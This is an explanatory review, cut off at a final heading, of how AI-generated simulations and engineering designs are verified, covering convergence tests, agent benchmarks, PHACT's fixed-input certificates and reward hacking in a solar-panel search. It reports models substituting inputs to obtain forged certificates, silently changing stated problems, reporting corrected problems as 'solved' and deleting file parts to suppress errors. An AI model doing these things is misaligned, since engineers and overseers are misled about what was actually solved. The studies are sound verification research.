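A program with the right equations can still give a bad answer if its grid is too coarse. Grid refinement tests this by solving the same problem on finer and finer grids. If $h$ is the grid spacing, the computed result usually behaves like

$$f(h)\approx f_0+C\,h^p,$$

where $f_0$ is the exact solution of the program's equations, $C$ is a constant and $p$ is the order of convergence. Halving $h$ divides the error by $2^p$.

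Suppose a program gives 1.16, then 1.04, then 1.01 as the engineer halves the spacing twice. The changes are 0.12 and 0.03. The second is a quarter of the first, so $2^p=4$ and $p=2$, which is second-order convergence. The formula also gives an estimate of the exact result:

$$f_0\approx1.01-\frac{1.04-1.01}{2^2-1}=1.00.$$

The errors on the three grids were therefore about 0.16, 0.04 and 0.01.

Two grids would not have been enough, because the values 1.04 and 1.01 would also fit a first-order method approaching 0.98. The third value rules this out. The calculation is also sensitive to rounding. If the three results are correct only to the nearest hundredth, the order could be from about 1.5 to 2.7, so a verifier should use more digits than the final report needs.

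The engineer can then compare the observed order with the order the numerical method should have. If a second-order method converges at first order, the implementation may contain a mistake, often in how it treats the boundary. A correct implementation can also show a lower order if the solution has a sharp jump or the grids are too coarse for the formula to apply.

Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions creates eight times as many cells, and if the time step must also be halved, the simulation takes about 16 times as much computation. Refinement also does not reduce model-form error.

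### Problems built around a known answer

Code verification needs a problem with a known solution. An engineer can create one by choosing a solution first, called a manufactured solution, and then working out which problem it solves. The solution doesn't have to be physically realistic, because the purpose is to test the code.

The temperature $u$ in a thin rod, for example, obeys $u_t=u_{xx}$, where the subscripts mean derivatives in time and space. The engineer might choose

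$$u=e^{-t}\sin(\pi x).$$

This doesn't satisfy the equation, since $u_t=-u$ and $u_{xx}=-\pi^2u$. But it does satisfy the equation with a heat source added:

$$u_t=u_{xx}+(\pi^2-1)\,e^{-t}\sin(\pi x).$$

The engineer runs the solver on several grids with this source and the matching starting and boundary values, then compares each result with the chosen $u$. If a second-order solver is correct, the error falls by a factor of about four each time the grid spacing halves, provided the time steps also shrink enough.

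Suppose the code contains a mistaken factor of one half, so that heat spreads at half the proper rate. After a short initial period, the program's temperature will be about 2.25 times the chosen temperature, however fine the grid. An ordinary grid-refinement test would miss this mistake because the program converges smoothly to the wrong answer.

A manufactured solution tests only the parts of the code that the chosen problem uses. It also can't show whether someone later set up the real problem correctly, so it complements the kind of comparison that Song and colleagues made.

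### A battery of physical tests

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a system that combines several of these ideas. A user describes a simulation in ordinary language, and a sequence of AI agents writes the MOOSE input, runs it and analyses the results. The last agent, called the Skeptic, tests each completed run against physical laws and labels it credible only if it passes every test.

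The main application is grain growth in copper. A metal consists of many small crystals, or grains, and when the metal is hot the larger grains grow while the smaller ones disappear. If $N_0$ is the number of grains at the start and $N$ the number at time $t$, theory predicts

$$\frac1N-\frac1{N_0}=kt,$$

where $k$ is a constant that increases with temperature. The Skeptic tests whether:

- the run reached its planned end time
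- it started with the requested number of grains
- the number of grains never rose
- $1/N$ followed a straight line with a positive slope, with a fit ($R^2$) of at least 0.90.

When there are runs at several temperatures, it also tests whether $k$ depends on temperature in the expected way.

Each failed test points to likely causes. A poor straight-line fit may mean that the run was too short, and a rising grain count may mean that the mesh was too coarse. A separate recovery program can then lengthen the run, refine the mesh or halve the first time step. It makes at most three attempts, and a corrected run must pass all the tests. Manna and colleagues checked the parts of this program but did not measure how often the full process of correction and retesting fixes a failed simulation.

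AutoMOOSE wrote valid input for all 25 grain-growth tasks. Nineteen runs finished and showed grain growth, and the Skeptic accepted 15. Those were exactly the 15 runs that passed the benchmark's own scoring rules. This agreement is weak evidence of the Skeptic's accuracy, because the scoring rules include nearly the same tests. No one independently judged which runs were right, so the rates of false acceptance and false rejection were not measured.

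Six of the ten rejected runs had not finished, which a simpler test would also have detected. The other four finished but fell slightly short of the required fit. Manna and colleagues say the grains in these runs coarsened correctly, so some of the four may have been false rejections. In a separate comparison at 450 kelvin, an expert's simulation would also have failed the Skeptic's test. Its fit was 0.75, because the grain count fell only from 15 to 13. The benchmark therefore contains no clear case in which the Skeptic caught a finished run with the wrong physics.

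Four of the unfinished runs used placeholder values instead of copper's properties, which made the grain boundaries move orders of magnitude too easily. Three of the four still passed the straight-line test, because boundaries that move 1,000 times too fast also produce a straight line, only a steeper one. If the runs had finished, the Skeptic might well have accepted them. Comparing the slope with its expected value would be a better test.

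The temperature test has a similar weakness. It recovers an activation energy, which controls how strongly the growth rate depends on temperature. The user supplies this value, so the simulation should reproduce it. In one set of runs, the specified value was 0.230 electronvolts but the recovered value was 0.296, which is 29% too high, even though the fit was excellent ($R^2=0.994$). The error arose because 15 grains are too few. The researchers used 1,000 simulations of different sizes to extrapolate to a very large system and obtained 0.228. This works like grid refinement, with the number of grains in place of the grid spacing.

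The Skeptic has stronger tests for a second problem, an iron–chromium alloy that separates into two phases. The total amount of chromium must stay constant, the free energy must fall overall, and the two phases must approach known compositions. In the one run the paper reports, the amount of chromium drifted by 6.3 parts per million, within the limit of 10. A simulation in which the alloy never changed would pass this conservation test but fail the other two.

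### Solvers that run and solvers that pass

Writing a new solver is harder than writing input for an established one. In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 168 scenes based on classic computer-graphics papers, including falling cloth, rising smoke and colliding billiard balls. Each agent received the geometry, the physical settings and a list of quantities to output, and had to write the physics code without using an existing simulation engine.

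The verifier then applied physical tests, usually three to five per scene, that the agents had not seen. For the billiard balls, it tested whether:

- the balls overlapped
- their total momentum changed only as the external forces required
- each ball moved as its stated velocity implied
- the contact forces between balls cancelled.

Hiding the tests makes sense, given how some of Rushdi's models behaved when the prompt mentioned invariants. The agents could still guess some of the tests, because a scene that requires an output called "contact distance" probably has a test for overlap.

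The final score is the average of a physical score and a visual score. For the visual score, GPT-5.6-Sol judges from 20 frames of the resulting video whether the expected events happen. A solver passes with an average of at least 60 out of 100.

| Model | Solvers that ran | Solvers that passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 82% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79% | 37% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38% | 8% |

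Even for the two best models, about half of the solvers that ran did not pass. The agents had only 30 minutes per solver and were told to make at most two rounds of corrections, so they would probably do better with more time. These failures also include visual ones, and the researchers describe the pass mark of 60 as preliminary.

An average score can hide a serious physical error. GPT-5.6-Sol's billiard simulation passed comfortably, scoring 99.5 visually and 73.7 physically, but it badly failed the momentum test. The change in the balls' total momentum didn't match the external forces the solver recorded. Either the motion or the record was wrong, and a viewer couldn't have seen the problem in the video.

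The opposite failure is a simulation in which almost nothing happens. In one scene, flowing air should turn a wind turbine and leave a spiral of smoke behind it. GPT-5.6-Sol's turbine barely responded but got a perfect physical score, because the forces and changes in momentum were all close to zero and therefore balanced. In another scene, GLM-5.3's stone arch collapsed when it should have stood, but it scored almost the same on physics as one that stood, because none of the physical tests required it to stay up.

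The visual judge is meant to catch such cases, and it agrees with human experts about as well as they agree with one another. But a solver with a perfect physical score needs only 20 points out of 100 from the judge to pass. Setting a minimum for each score would fix this, as would simple numerical tests of the expected event, such as whether the rotor turns.

### Training a model on the verifier's scores

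The same kinds of check can supply the scores for training. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained small language models to write programs for partial differential equations, which describe quantities that vary in both space and time. The verifier runs each program on problems the model has not seen and calculates a reward with three factors:

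$$\text{reward}=V\cdot e^{-L_{\text{traj}}/T_1}\cdot e^{-L_{\text{phys}}/T_2}.$$

The first factor, $V$, is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right shape, and 0 otherwise. In the second factor, $L_{\text{traj}}$ is the relative error against a hidden reference solution. The constants $T_1$ and $T_2$ set how quickly the reward falls as the errors grow. If $T_1$ were 0.1, a 1% error would multiply the reward by 0.90 and a 10% error by 0.37.

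The third factor compares the program's residual with that of the reference solution, which isn't exactly zero because the reference also comes from a grid. A residual smaller than the reference's does not raise the score. A motionless output with zero residual would score poorly on the second factor unless the true solution was motionless.

This verifier needs reference solutions, so it works only where a trustworthy solver already exists. The hope is that the model will learn methods it can also use where no such solver exists.

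The model first learned to imitate a collection of working solvers that covered eight families of equations and 71 numerical schemes. The researchers had checked this collection with grid refinement and manufactured solutions. The model then trained on the verifier's rewards for its own programs. The imitation stage was necessary because untrained models rarely wrote a program that ran, so the verifier had almost nothing to score.

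The next table gives results on the eight families used in training. Qwen2.5-Coder is an open model available in several sizes, given in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Programs that passed | At least one of eight passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, trained | 63% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, trained | 68% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, trained | 89% | 97% |
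| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23% | 47% |

The improvement over the untrained models is much stronger evidence that the training works than the comparison with larger models is. That comparison is limited because the trained models had practised on the same eight families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, and all the models had to write each program in one go, without running or debugging it. The improvement was also uneven. On the equations for incompressible fluid flow, the 3B and 7B models had an average single-attempt pass rate of zero, while the 14B model's was 62%.

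Cai and colleagues tested the accuracy factor's effect in a separate experiment with the 7B model. Rewarding programs merely for running gave a pass rate of 58%, and adding the accuracy factor raised it to 71%. The 58% pass rate is surprisingly high, given how often code that runs is wrong elsewhere. The likely reason is that the model had already learned sound numerical methods in the first stage, so the programs that ran were often right.

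The gains carried over to some unseen equations. On ten equations absent from both stages, the share for which the 7B model wrote at least one passing program in eight attempts rose from 28% after the first stage to 57% after the second. The typical error of its best program fell from about 15% to 0.4%.

The model did best where it could recombine methods it had already learned. One unseen equation combines flow, diffusion and a chemical reaction. The model failed to solve it in eight attempts after the first stage, but solved it after the second with an error of 0.15%. Its program adapted a method from a related flow equation and added the missing terms. The model also did well on the heat equation, a simpler version of one it had trained on. It still had difficulty with the Korteweg–De Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water, and even with an equation that combines only flow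 and diffusion.

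## Can a model pass the check by changing the question?

A model can pass by changing the question if the verifier accepts values from the model that the question had already fixed. The verifier will then certify a correct answer to a different problem. Vyas and Stoev measured this in their own system, Physics-Anchored Certification (PHACT), and found a simple way to prevent it, which is to have the verifier read the fixed values from the user's goal and calculate the result itself. A model can still alter the problem when the user's words are turned into those fixed values.

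### What PHACT does

The filter example at the start comes from PHACT, a system in which a model proposes a design, which a physics engine then checks. The physics engine is ordinary code containing published equations.

The check can return "certified", "impossible" or "unknown". "Impossible" is less reliable than "certified" because it is usually based on failed attempts, and a design that nobody tried might still work.

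Vyas and Stoev wrote ten achievable goals and five impossible ones in each of five fields. The proposer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. The table shows the results for the achievable goals.

| Field | Typical goal | Certified | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone aerodynamics | Size rotors to hover with a given thrust | 8 of 10 | 2 timeouts |
| DNA thermodynamics | Design a strand that is stable at a given temperature | 8 of 10 | 2 stalled runs |
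| Gravitational waves | Confirm a property of two orbiting bodies | 9 of 10 | 1 stalled run |
| Electrical filters | Choose parts for a given cutoff frequency | 10 of 10 | None |
| Drug formulation | Keep nanoparticles from clumping | 9 of 10 | 1 wrong "impossible" |

With the engine, the model gave a valid design in 44 of 50 cases, compared with 26 without it. The 95% confidence intervals, 76–94% and 39–65%, don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison favours PHACT in one way, since the model could revise a failed design with the engine but gave only a single answer without it. Successful runs typically needed one or two calls to the engine.

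Only one of the six misses was a wrong verdict. In the three stalled runs, the model read the engine's rejection and stopped without submitting another design. Vyas and Stoev point out that none of the six was a false certificate. They also say that every certificate the system granted was true. But for the achievable goals this is close to circular, because the same engine granted and judged the certificates.

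For 7 of the 25 impossible goals, the model produced designs that the engine accepted when the researchers checked them afterwards. The model had worked without the engine and had no option to refuse. An impossible goal has no valid design, so an accepted design must meet a different goal or exploit a gap in the check. Five of the seven goals were in astrophysics, where the engine accepted a design for every impossible goal.

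### A different pair of black holes

One astrophysics goal states that two orbiting bodies have masses of 36 and 29 times the mass of the Sun, and asks the system to verify that their chirp mass is 50. The chirp mass is a combination of the two masses that largely determines how quickly the pitch of their gravitational waves rises as they spiral together:

$$M_c=\frac{(m_1m_2)^{3/5}}{(m_1+m_2)^{1/5}}.$$

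For these two bodies it is

$$M_c=\frac{(36\times 29)^{3/5}}{(36+29)^{1/5}}\approx 28.1,$$

so the correct response is to refuse.

Suppose the model supplies all three inputs to the engine's check: two masses and a claimed chirp mass. If it submits masses of 36 and 29 with a chirp mass of 50, the check fails. But for two equal masses $m$, the chirp mass is $M_c=m/2^{1/5}\approx0.871m$, so two masses of about 57.4 give the 50 the user asked for. The model could also keep the 36 and replace the 29 with about 96. The engine will correctly confirm that either pair gives a chirp mass of 50.

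The engine can't detect the substitution because the instruction not to change the masses appears only in the prompt, which the engine never receives. Vyas and Stoev call the result a forged certificate. The term doesn't imply an intention to deceive, since a model that keeps adjusting its input until a check passes will also produce one.

### Fixing the inputs

PHACT prevents the substitution by limiting which values the model can set. Values stated in the goal go into a record that the model can't change. The model fills in only what the goal leaves open, such as the size of a resistor. The engine calculates everything else, including the quantity the certificate is about.

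For the two black holes, the check then works as follows.

1. The record contains the masses 36 and 29 and the required chirp mass of 50.
2. The model asks for the check, but it can't send any masses.
3. The engine reads 36 and 29 from the record and calculates 28.1.
4. Since 28.1 is not 50, the engine refuses and reports which input would have to change. The goal fixes that input, so the request is impossible.

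The record's contents should depend on the goal. If an engineer wants a 1,000-hertz filter made from any parts, the model may choose both the resistor and the capacitor. If the engineer already has a 100-nanofarad capacitor, that value belongs in the record and the model may choose only the resistor. If the engineer has also soldered in a 1,000-ohm resistor, the model has nothing left to choose, and the cutoff is 1,592 hertz. If the model could still submit a 159-nanofarad capacitor, it would get a certificate for a filter the engineer doesn't have.

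### How often the check certified the wrong system

To test the attack, Vyas and Stoev ran three impossible astrophysics goals five times each. They varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely next word. They also brought back an old bug that made the engine keep a certificate once any intermediate check had passed. The table gives the number of false certificates.

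| Condition | Model supplies the masses | Engine reads fixed masses |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 10 of 15 | Not part of this test |
| Temperature 1 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Temperature 0, faulty engine | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

They then ran all 25 impossible goals at temperature 0. When the model could supply the values, Gemini obtained two false certificates and Llama 3.3 70B obtained one. With fixed inputs, neither obtained any. The 50 fixed-input runs and the 30 in the table's last column make up the paper's main result of no false certificates in 80 trials.

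The rates without the fix are less precise than they look because repeated runs at temperature 0 are not independent. The researchers report that the runs they compared made identical calls to the engine. Two goals that failed every time would produce 10 of 15, and the same two goals could account for Gemini's 2 of 25. Oddly, the faulty engine produced fewer false certificates, though it should make them easier to get. The figures show that the substitution happens readily on some goals, but they are a poor estimate of how often it would happen on others.

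The result of zero failures with fixed inputs is easier to trust, mainly because the model cannot send the engine a different mass, whatever it writes. The 80 trials are weaker evidence, since that many independent trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 4%. They are useful for testing whether the researchers built the system as they intended.

### Permission to refuse, and a solver without a language model

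Some of PHACT's advantage might come from allowing the model to answer "impossible", so Vyas and Stoev also explicitly allowed that answer when they tested the model without the engine.

| How Gemini 2.5 Flash worked | False certifications on 25 impossible goals |
|---|---|
| No engine, had to answer | 7 |
| No engine, allowed to refuse | 2 |
| Engine that accepts values from the model | 2 |
| Engine with fixed inputs | 0 |

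Allowing the model to refuse removed most of the false certifications. On this measure it did as well as an engine that accepted values from the model, which suggests that adding a verifier does little to prevent question substitution unless someone also controls its inputs. However, allowing refusal also led the model to refuse four achievable goals and left the user with unchecked designs.

A second comparison removed the language model instead. Rearranging the filter's cutoff formula into $R=1/(2\pi f_cC)$ gives the resistor value directly. A short program using this kind of calculation solved all seven filter targets and all seven chirp-mass targets that the researchers tried. Where such a formula exists, the physics doesn't need a language model. Vyas and Stoev conclude that the model's contribution is to understand requests in ordinary language and to work across unrelated fields. This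 limits the guarantee, because the engine can't check whether the model understood the request.

### Feedback and stalled runs

The researchers also tested whether more detailed feedback helps the model correct a design. They compared three versions: the size of the error alone, a formula for the correction, and the input to change and its effect on the result. The table shows the average number of engine calls before certification.

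| Task | Error size | Formula | Input to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical filter | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| Drug formulation | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| DNA strand with two requirements | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.70 |

An average of 1.00 means the first design passed every time, so the model never needed feedback. Only the DNA task really tests the feedback. Its two requirements depend on the same inputs, so a change that satisfies one can break the other, and no simple formula gives the answer. Naming the input to change reduced the number of calls on this task by about a third.

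Weaker models often failed to finish. Llama 3.3 70B produced 26 valid designs without the engine, the same as Gemini, but only 33 with it. Nearly all of its shortfall came from stalled runs, in which it read the engine's correction, wrote the right value in its reply and never submitted it. Software that detected these stalls and prompted the model again would probably recover many of those designs, but Vyas and Stoev have not tested this.

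Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, stalled on all 25 impossible goals. It obtained no false certificates, and the researchers describe it as unusable but not unsafe. They ran it only with the check that accepts values from the model, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with fixed inputs.

PHACT's evidence is narrow in other ways. The researchers wrote all 75 goals and decided which were impossible. Their company, Heysuvi Labs, paid for the study and offers an interface based on PHACT. The engines use fairly simple formulas, so a certificate can't account for physics those formulas leave out. The main proposer was much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

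### Newer models that correct the question

Some newer models reliably refuse impossible requests, but others notice the flaw and then answer a different question. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other changed a single value or assumption so that the situation could not exist. Two independent methods had to agree on every numerical answer to one part in a million. The models had no tools and no warning about flaws, and they had to end each reply with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

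GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each rejected all 30 impossible versions. Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version of the problem and still reported the original as "solved".

Eight of the 11 problems concerned a beam lying on a bed that can push up on it but can't hold it down. In one of them, heavy loads towards one end make the other end rise by 3.49 millimetres. The impossible version adds a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 millimetres *down*. GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but ignored the gauge and returned the numbers for the lifted beam. Two weaker models did worse. Sonnet 5 took the reading as proof that the end had stayed down, and Haiku 4.5 based its calculation on the reading.

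Fable's reply might help an engineer, who could see that the gauge reading was probably a mistake. But a program that reads only the status would get numbers marked "solved". In five of the 11 replies, the correction appeared only in the prose, not in the structured answer that a program would read. A numerical verifier would also confirm the numbers, because they are correct for a beam without that gauge reading. It would reject them only if it had the reading as a fixed value that the solution must match.

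Skill at solving problems does not reliably predict this behaviour. On a separate set of 25 ordinary problems, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 and GPT-5.5 solved 16. But Opus 4.8 rejected 7 of the 30 impossible versions, while GPT-5.5 rejected 28.

The answer format also makes a large difference. In a later test of four Anthropic models, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The arrows show the change from the original format to the new one.

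| Model | Impossible versions rejected | Valid versions solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

The new format almost eliminated missed flaws, but three of the four models solved fewer valid problems. The change wasn't worth making for Sonnet 5.5, which handled both versions correctly in 25 pairs, down from 26. The PHACT test showed a similar trade-off, where permission to refuse led the model to turn down achievable goals.

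One run of such a test isn't enough to judge a model. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible versions in its first three runs, then only 12 in a later run with the same prompt. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the provider had changed the model or the model's answers vary that much between runs. They also relied on language models, not human experts, to judge whether a reply had recognised the flaw.

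### Models that change a problem without saying so

A reader can see the change in Fable's reply, but a model can also change the question without saying so. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the term "modeling drift" for cases where a model departs from the stated problem and then reasons consistently about its own version.

In the researchers' main example, a charged ball slides along a horizontal rail to point B, then follows a quarter-circle of radius $R$ into an electric field. The model wrote that B was higher than the starting point by $R$, although the rail is horizontal. Its energy equation then gave a squared speed of $-gR$, which is impossible. The model set the electric field to zero and continued without correcting the heights. With the values in the researchers' test code, the correct squared speed is $3gR$.

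A verifier that tested only whether each step followed from the model's assumptions could miss that the model had changed them. Yang and colleagues therefore trained models to write out the problem first, including the objects, conditions and equations. Software compared this description with a reference version and rewarded a close match. Training also rewarded correct final answers and solutions that passed tests of physical laws.

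On PhysReason, a set of physics problems, an open model with 8 billion parameters improved from 30.0% to 47.9%. Training that rewarded only correct final answers raised it to 32.8%. Part of the difference came from training on example solutions that the researchers had rewritten in the new format. Without that stage, the model reached 37.3%.

These experiments used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so they don't show how often leading models silently change a problem. There is some evidence that stronger models do it too. *SciCode-Verified* (2026), an audit of a scientific programming benchmark, describes a task that explicitly specified an unusual form of the equations for a fluid-type solver. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 all used the textbook form instead, and their answers didn't mention the change. The models used the right equations when the instructions repeated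 them at the point where the model had to write the code. Repeating the fixed conditions is an easy precaution that other systems could copy.

Models may also change a problem because it looks too easy. *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics* (2026) reports that one common failure of a leading model working with computer algebra software was misreading the problem, typically because the model treated the actual problem as trivial. The software could do the algebra correctly without detecting the misreading.

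### Translating the goal for the verifier

PHACT's guarantee applies only if the record contains the right values. If a language model fills in the record from the user's request, it can write 57.4 instead of 36, and the engine will certify the wrong system. The forgery tests didn't measure this risk, because they tested what the model could do after the goal had fixed the values.

Translation often requires more than copying two masses from a sentence. For example, astronomers can quote the masses of merging black holes either as they are at the source or as they appear at the detector, after the expansion of the universe has stretched the waves. For the first merger detected, the two differ by about 9%. A record with the right numbers under the wrong convention will give a wrong chirp mass.

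In the checker that Yang and colleagues used in training, such errors produced both false rejections and false acceptances. A small language model translated each solution into Python, which the checker then tested. The checker completely rejected 4.9% of the correct solutions that ran. The researchers report a false acceptance rate of 15.8%. In addition, 19.4% of all solutions scored zero on these tests, nearly always because the code crashed or its variables didn't match the ones the checker required.

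One false rejection came from a mismatch in sign conventions. A solution about a gas cycle defined $W$ as the work done *on* the gas, which is a standard choice, while the checker used $W$ for the work done *by* the gas. The translator matched the two because they had the same letter, so the correct solution failed four of its nine tests.

The opposite error occurred in a problem about an electrical circuit with a resistance $R$ and an inductance $L$. The width of its resonance is the difference between two frequencies,

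$$\omega_\pm=\pm\frac{R}{2L}+\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{4L^2}+\frac{1}{LC}},$$

where $C$ is the capacitance. The square roots cancel, leaving $R/L$. The model's code subtracted the frequencies correctly, but its written answer was $R/(2L)$. The checker tested only the code and gave full marks. Method 5 in the cosmic-string search probably got through in the same way.

Translation is harder for a full simulator, which needs many more values than two masses. Song and colleagues' system compares a simulation file with a language model's reading of the request, and they found that better readings led to better files. But their main comparison mostly concerns the structure of the equations, so a file with a changed number can pass. Of 766 imperfect files that models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties. These scored 0.94 on average, above the pass mark of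 0.85. Replacing 36 with 57.4 is this kind of error, so a verifier needs to compare the numbers separately.

A model can also change the question when it tries to repair a file. Song and colleagues describe how a model may respond to an error message by deleting the part of the file that caused the error. If that part describes how a quantity changes over time, the file will then run without errors but solve for a steady state.

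Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) describe a similar case in *Reliability by Architecture*, involving simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. During development, a model rewrote an input file to remove some warnings and also deleted the event that drove the simulation. The simulator exited without taking any time steps. Their system now makes small edits to the existing file where possible and checks that each edit preserves the parts that already worked.

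They also distinguish whether an input is physically possible from whether it is what the user asked for. A permeability, which measures how easily fluid moves through rock, may be reasonable but belong to a different layer. No test of physical plausibility will catch that, so their software compares the input with the request. It doesn't silently replace a requested value with one that works better.

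Fixed rules did much of the translation more reliably than the language model. When Taverniers and colleagues gave the model current documentation and example files, the number of structurally valid inputs rose from 5 of 20 to 20 of 20. But all 20 simulations met the acceptance conditions only when fixed rules prepared the complete input. A language model still extracts the requested values, and the system can miss a choice the user never specified. It logs the defaults that its rules supply, but not values that the language model made up.

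Formal mathematics has a close equivalent to PHACT's fixed record. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks Lean proofs with a tool called Comparator. Comparator holds a trusted copy of the theorem and confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement, so the model can't substitute an easier one. The system still needs a separate reviewer to detect a misunderstanding of the problem.

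The person who made an engineering request is often its best reviewer. Before running the check, the software could display the values it has fixed, with their units and conventions, and list its assumptions. The user could confirm "masses 36 and 29, measured at the source" in a few seconds, but reviewing a simulation with hundreds of settings would take much longer.

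## Can a design pass the simulator and still be unphysical?

A design can pass a simulator and still be impossible to build, or fail once built. Sometimes a search finds a flaw in the simulator that gives a bad design a high score. Other times the simulator works as intended but leaves out the physics that makes the real design fail.

Reward hacking means raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how a program computes it. It is common in many kinds of machine learning, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows in a collection of 26 surprising results from the field. A search is especially prone to it because it tries many designs and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

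### Solar panels that floated

A flat solar panel collects little light early and late in the day because the sun's rays strike it at a shallow angle. At 7 a.m. on the summer solstice in Boston, it receives about a third of the light it would if it faced the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues proposed arranging solar cells in three-dimensional shapes, such as an open cube with cells on its floor and four walls. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026) looked for better shapes using ERA, the same kind of tree search Brenner had applied to cosmic strings.

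The researchers began by giving the 2012 paper to Antigravity, a Google coding agent. It found the original simulation code, got it running and reproduced the results for the flat panel and the cube. It also found several small errors, including a refraction calculation that used out-of-date values for light on its second bounce. The researchers corrected these errors, but more serious flaws remained.

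Each candidate in the search was a Python function that returned a list of triangular panels, with nine coordinates for each triangle. The simulator calculated how much energy the panels would collect in Boston on 21 June, using six-minute steps from sunrise to sunset.

1. It calculated the sun's direction.
2. It divided each panel into small cells and traced a ray from the centre of each cell towards the sun. If the ray hit another panel, the cell was in shadow.
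3. It calculated the power that each lit cell absorbed.
4. It followed the reflected light for one bounce and added any power that another panel absorbed from it.

An unshaded panel of area $A$ produces the power

$$P=T(\theta)\,I\cos\theta\,A\,\eta ,$$

where $I$ is the strength of the sunlight and $\theta$ is the angle between the rays and a line perpendicular to the panel. $T(\theta)$ is the fraction of light that gets through the transparent cover, about 86% when the light arrives straight on. The efficiency $\eta$ is 12%. The score was the total energy for the day.

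The first searches found designs that scored about four times as high as a flat panel. In the best of them, panels floated unsupported near the top of the permitted volume, so light could pass beneath them to the panels below. The simulator calculated only light, so it did not penalize missing supports. Other early designs placed panels outside the permitted volume, where they avoided shadows.

Antigravity identified the floating panels and proposed a connectivity test. It uses breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network.

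1. Round the coordinates of every corner, so that corners in the same place match.
2. Start with the triangles that touch the ground.
3. Add every triangle that shares a corner with one already on the list, and repeat until there are no more to add.
4. If the list contains fewer triangles than the design, some panels have no connection to the ground. The design then receives a heavy penalty.

This connectivity test is quick to compute, but a structure that passes may still be unable to stand. For example, a large panel that touches its neighbour at a single corner passes, as does a heavy roof on a very thin post. The test can also wrongly reject a design in which the corner of one panel rests halfway along the edge of another, because the two panels touch without sharing a corner.

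With the floating panels gone, the search produced new high-scoring designs that contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels. When the gap between panels was tiny, the ray tracer failed to detect that one blocked the other, so it let light pass through solid panels. Two panels a tenth of a millimetre apart could then both collect the same sunlight, doubling the score.

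Brenner and colleagues responded by penalizing overlapping panels. A check on energy conservation could also have helped, because no structure can absorb more power than the sunlight that falls on its outline, as seen from the sun. A verifier can calculate that limit without any information about the bug, but it would catch only designs whose false gains pushed their calculated power above the limit.

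### Search, inspect, repair

The researchers made these repairs in a cycle. They ran a search, examined the best designs, changed the simulator or the score to rule out any exploit they found, and searched again. Antigravity wrote the code changes and, according to the paper's outline of the cycle, inspected the designs together with a human expert who was directing the search. The paper doesn't say which exploits Antigravity would have found alone.

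The cycle stops when nobody can find another exploit, which doesn't prove that none remains. The cycle still made a large difference. Some early designs scored four times as high as the flat panel, while no later design scored more than 2.3 times as high, although those early designs may have had a different limit on panel area.

| Design | Panel area, as a multiple of the base | Energy in one day (mWh) | Compared with flat panel |
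|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012 | 1.00 |
| High Table | 3 | 2,012 | 1.99 |
| Open cube from 2012 | 5 | 2,265 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity | 5 | 2,331 | 2.30 |
| Tilted Waffle | Up to 20 | 2,314 | 2.29 |

These energies are tiny because they correspond to a base about 3.5 centimetres across, but the paper describes a structure 20 metres wide. The ratios should be the same at either size, since the simulator treats light as straight rays.

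The High Table has vertical walls facing east and west, joined by a flat roof. It collects 88.8% of the open cube's energy with 40% less panel area. The cavity is open to the south and has a dividing wall down the middle. It collects 2.9% more energy than the cube with the same panel area. All the three-dimensional designs use more panel area than the flat one. Per square metre of panel, the High Table collects about two thirds as much energy as a flat panel, and the cavity collects less than half. The designs therefore make most sense where roof space is scarcer than panels.

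The cavity's advantage over the cube is small enough that numerical error could matter. The paper reports no test with smaller cells or shorter time steps, a natural check after a search had exploited the ray tracer's limited resolution.

The Tilted Waffle, a grid of closely spaced walls, had up to four times the panel area of the cavity but collected slightly less energy. Brenner and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a physical limit, because crowded panels shade one another. But if the search could use fewer than its 50 panels, the 50-panel limit also allowed the cavity. In that case, the best design within that limit collects at least as much energy as the cavity, and the search did not find it.

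### Impossible scores in mathematics

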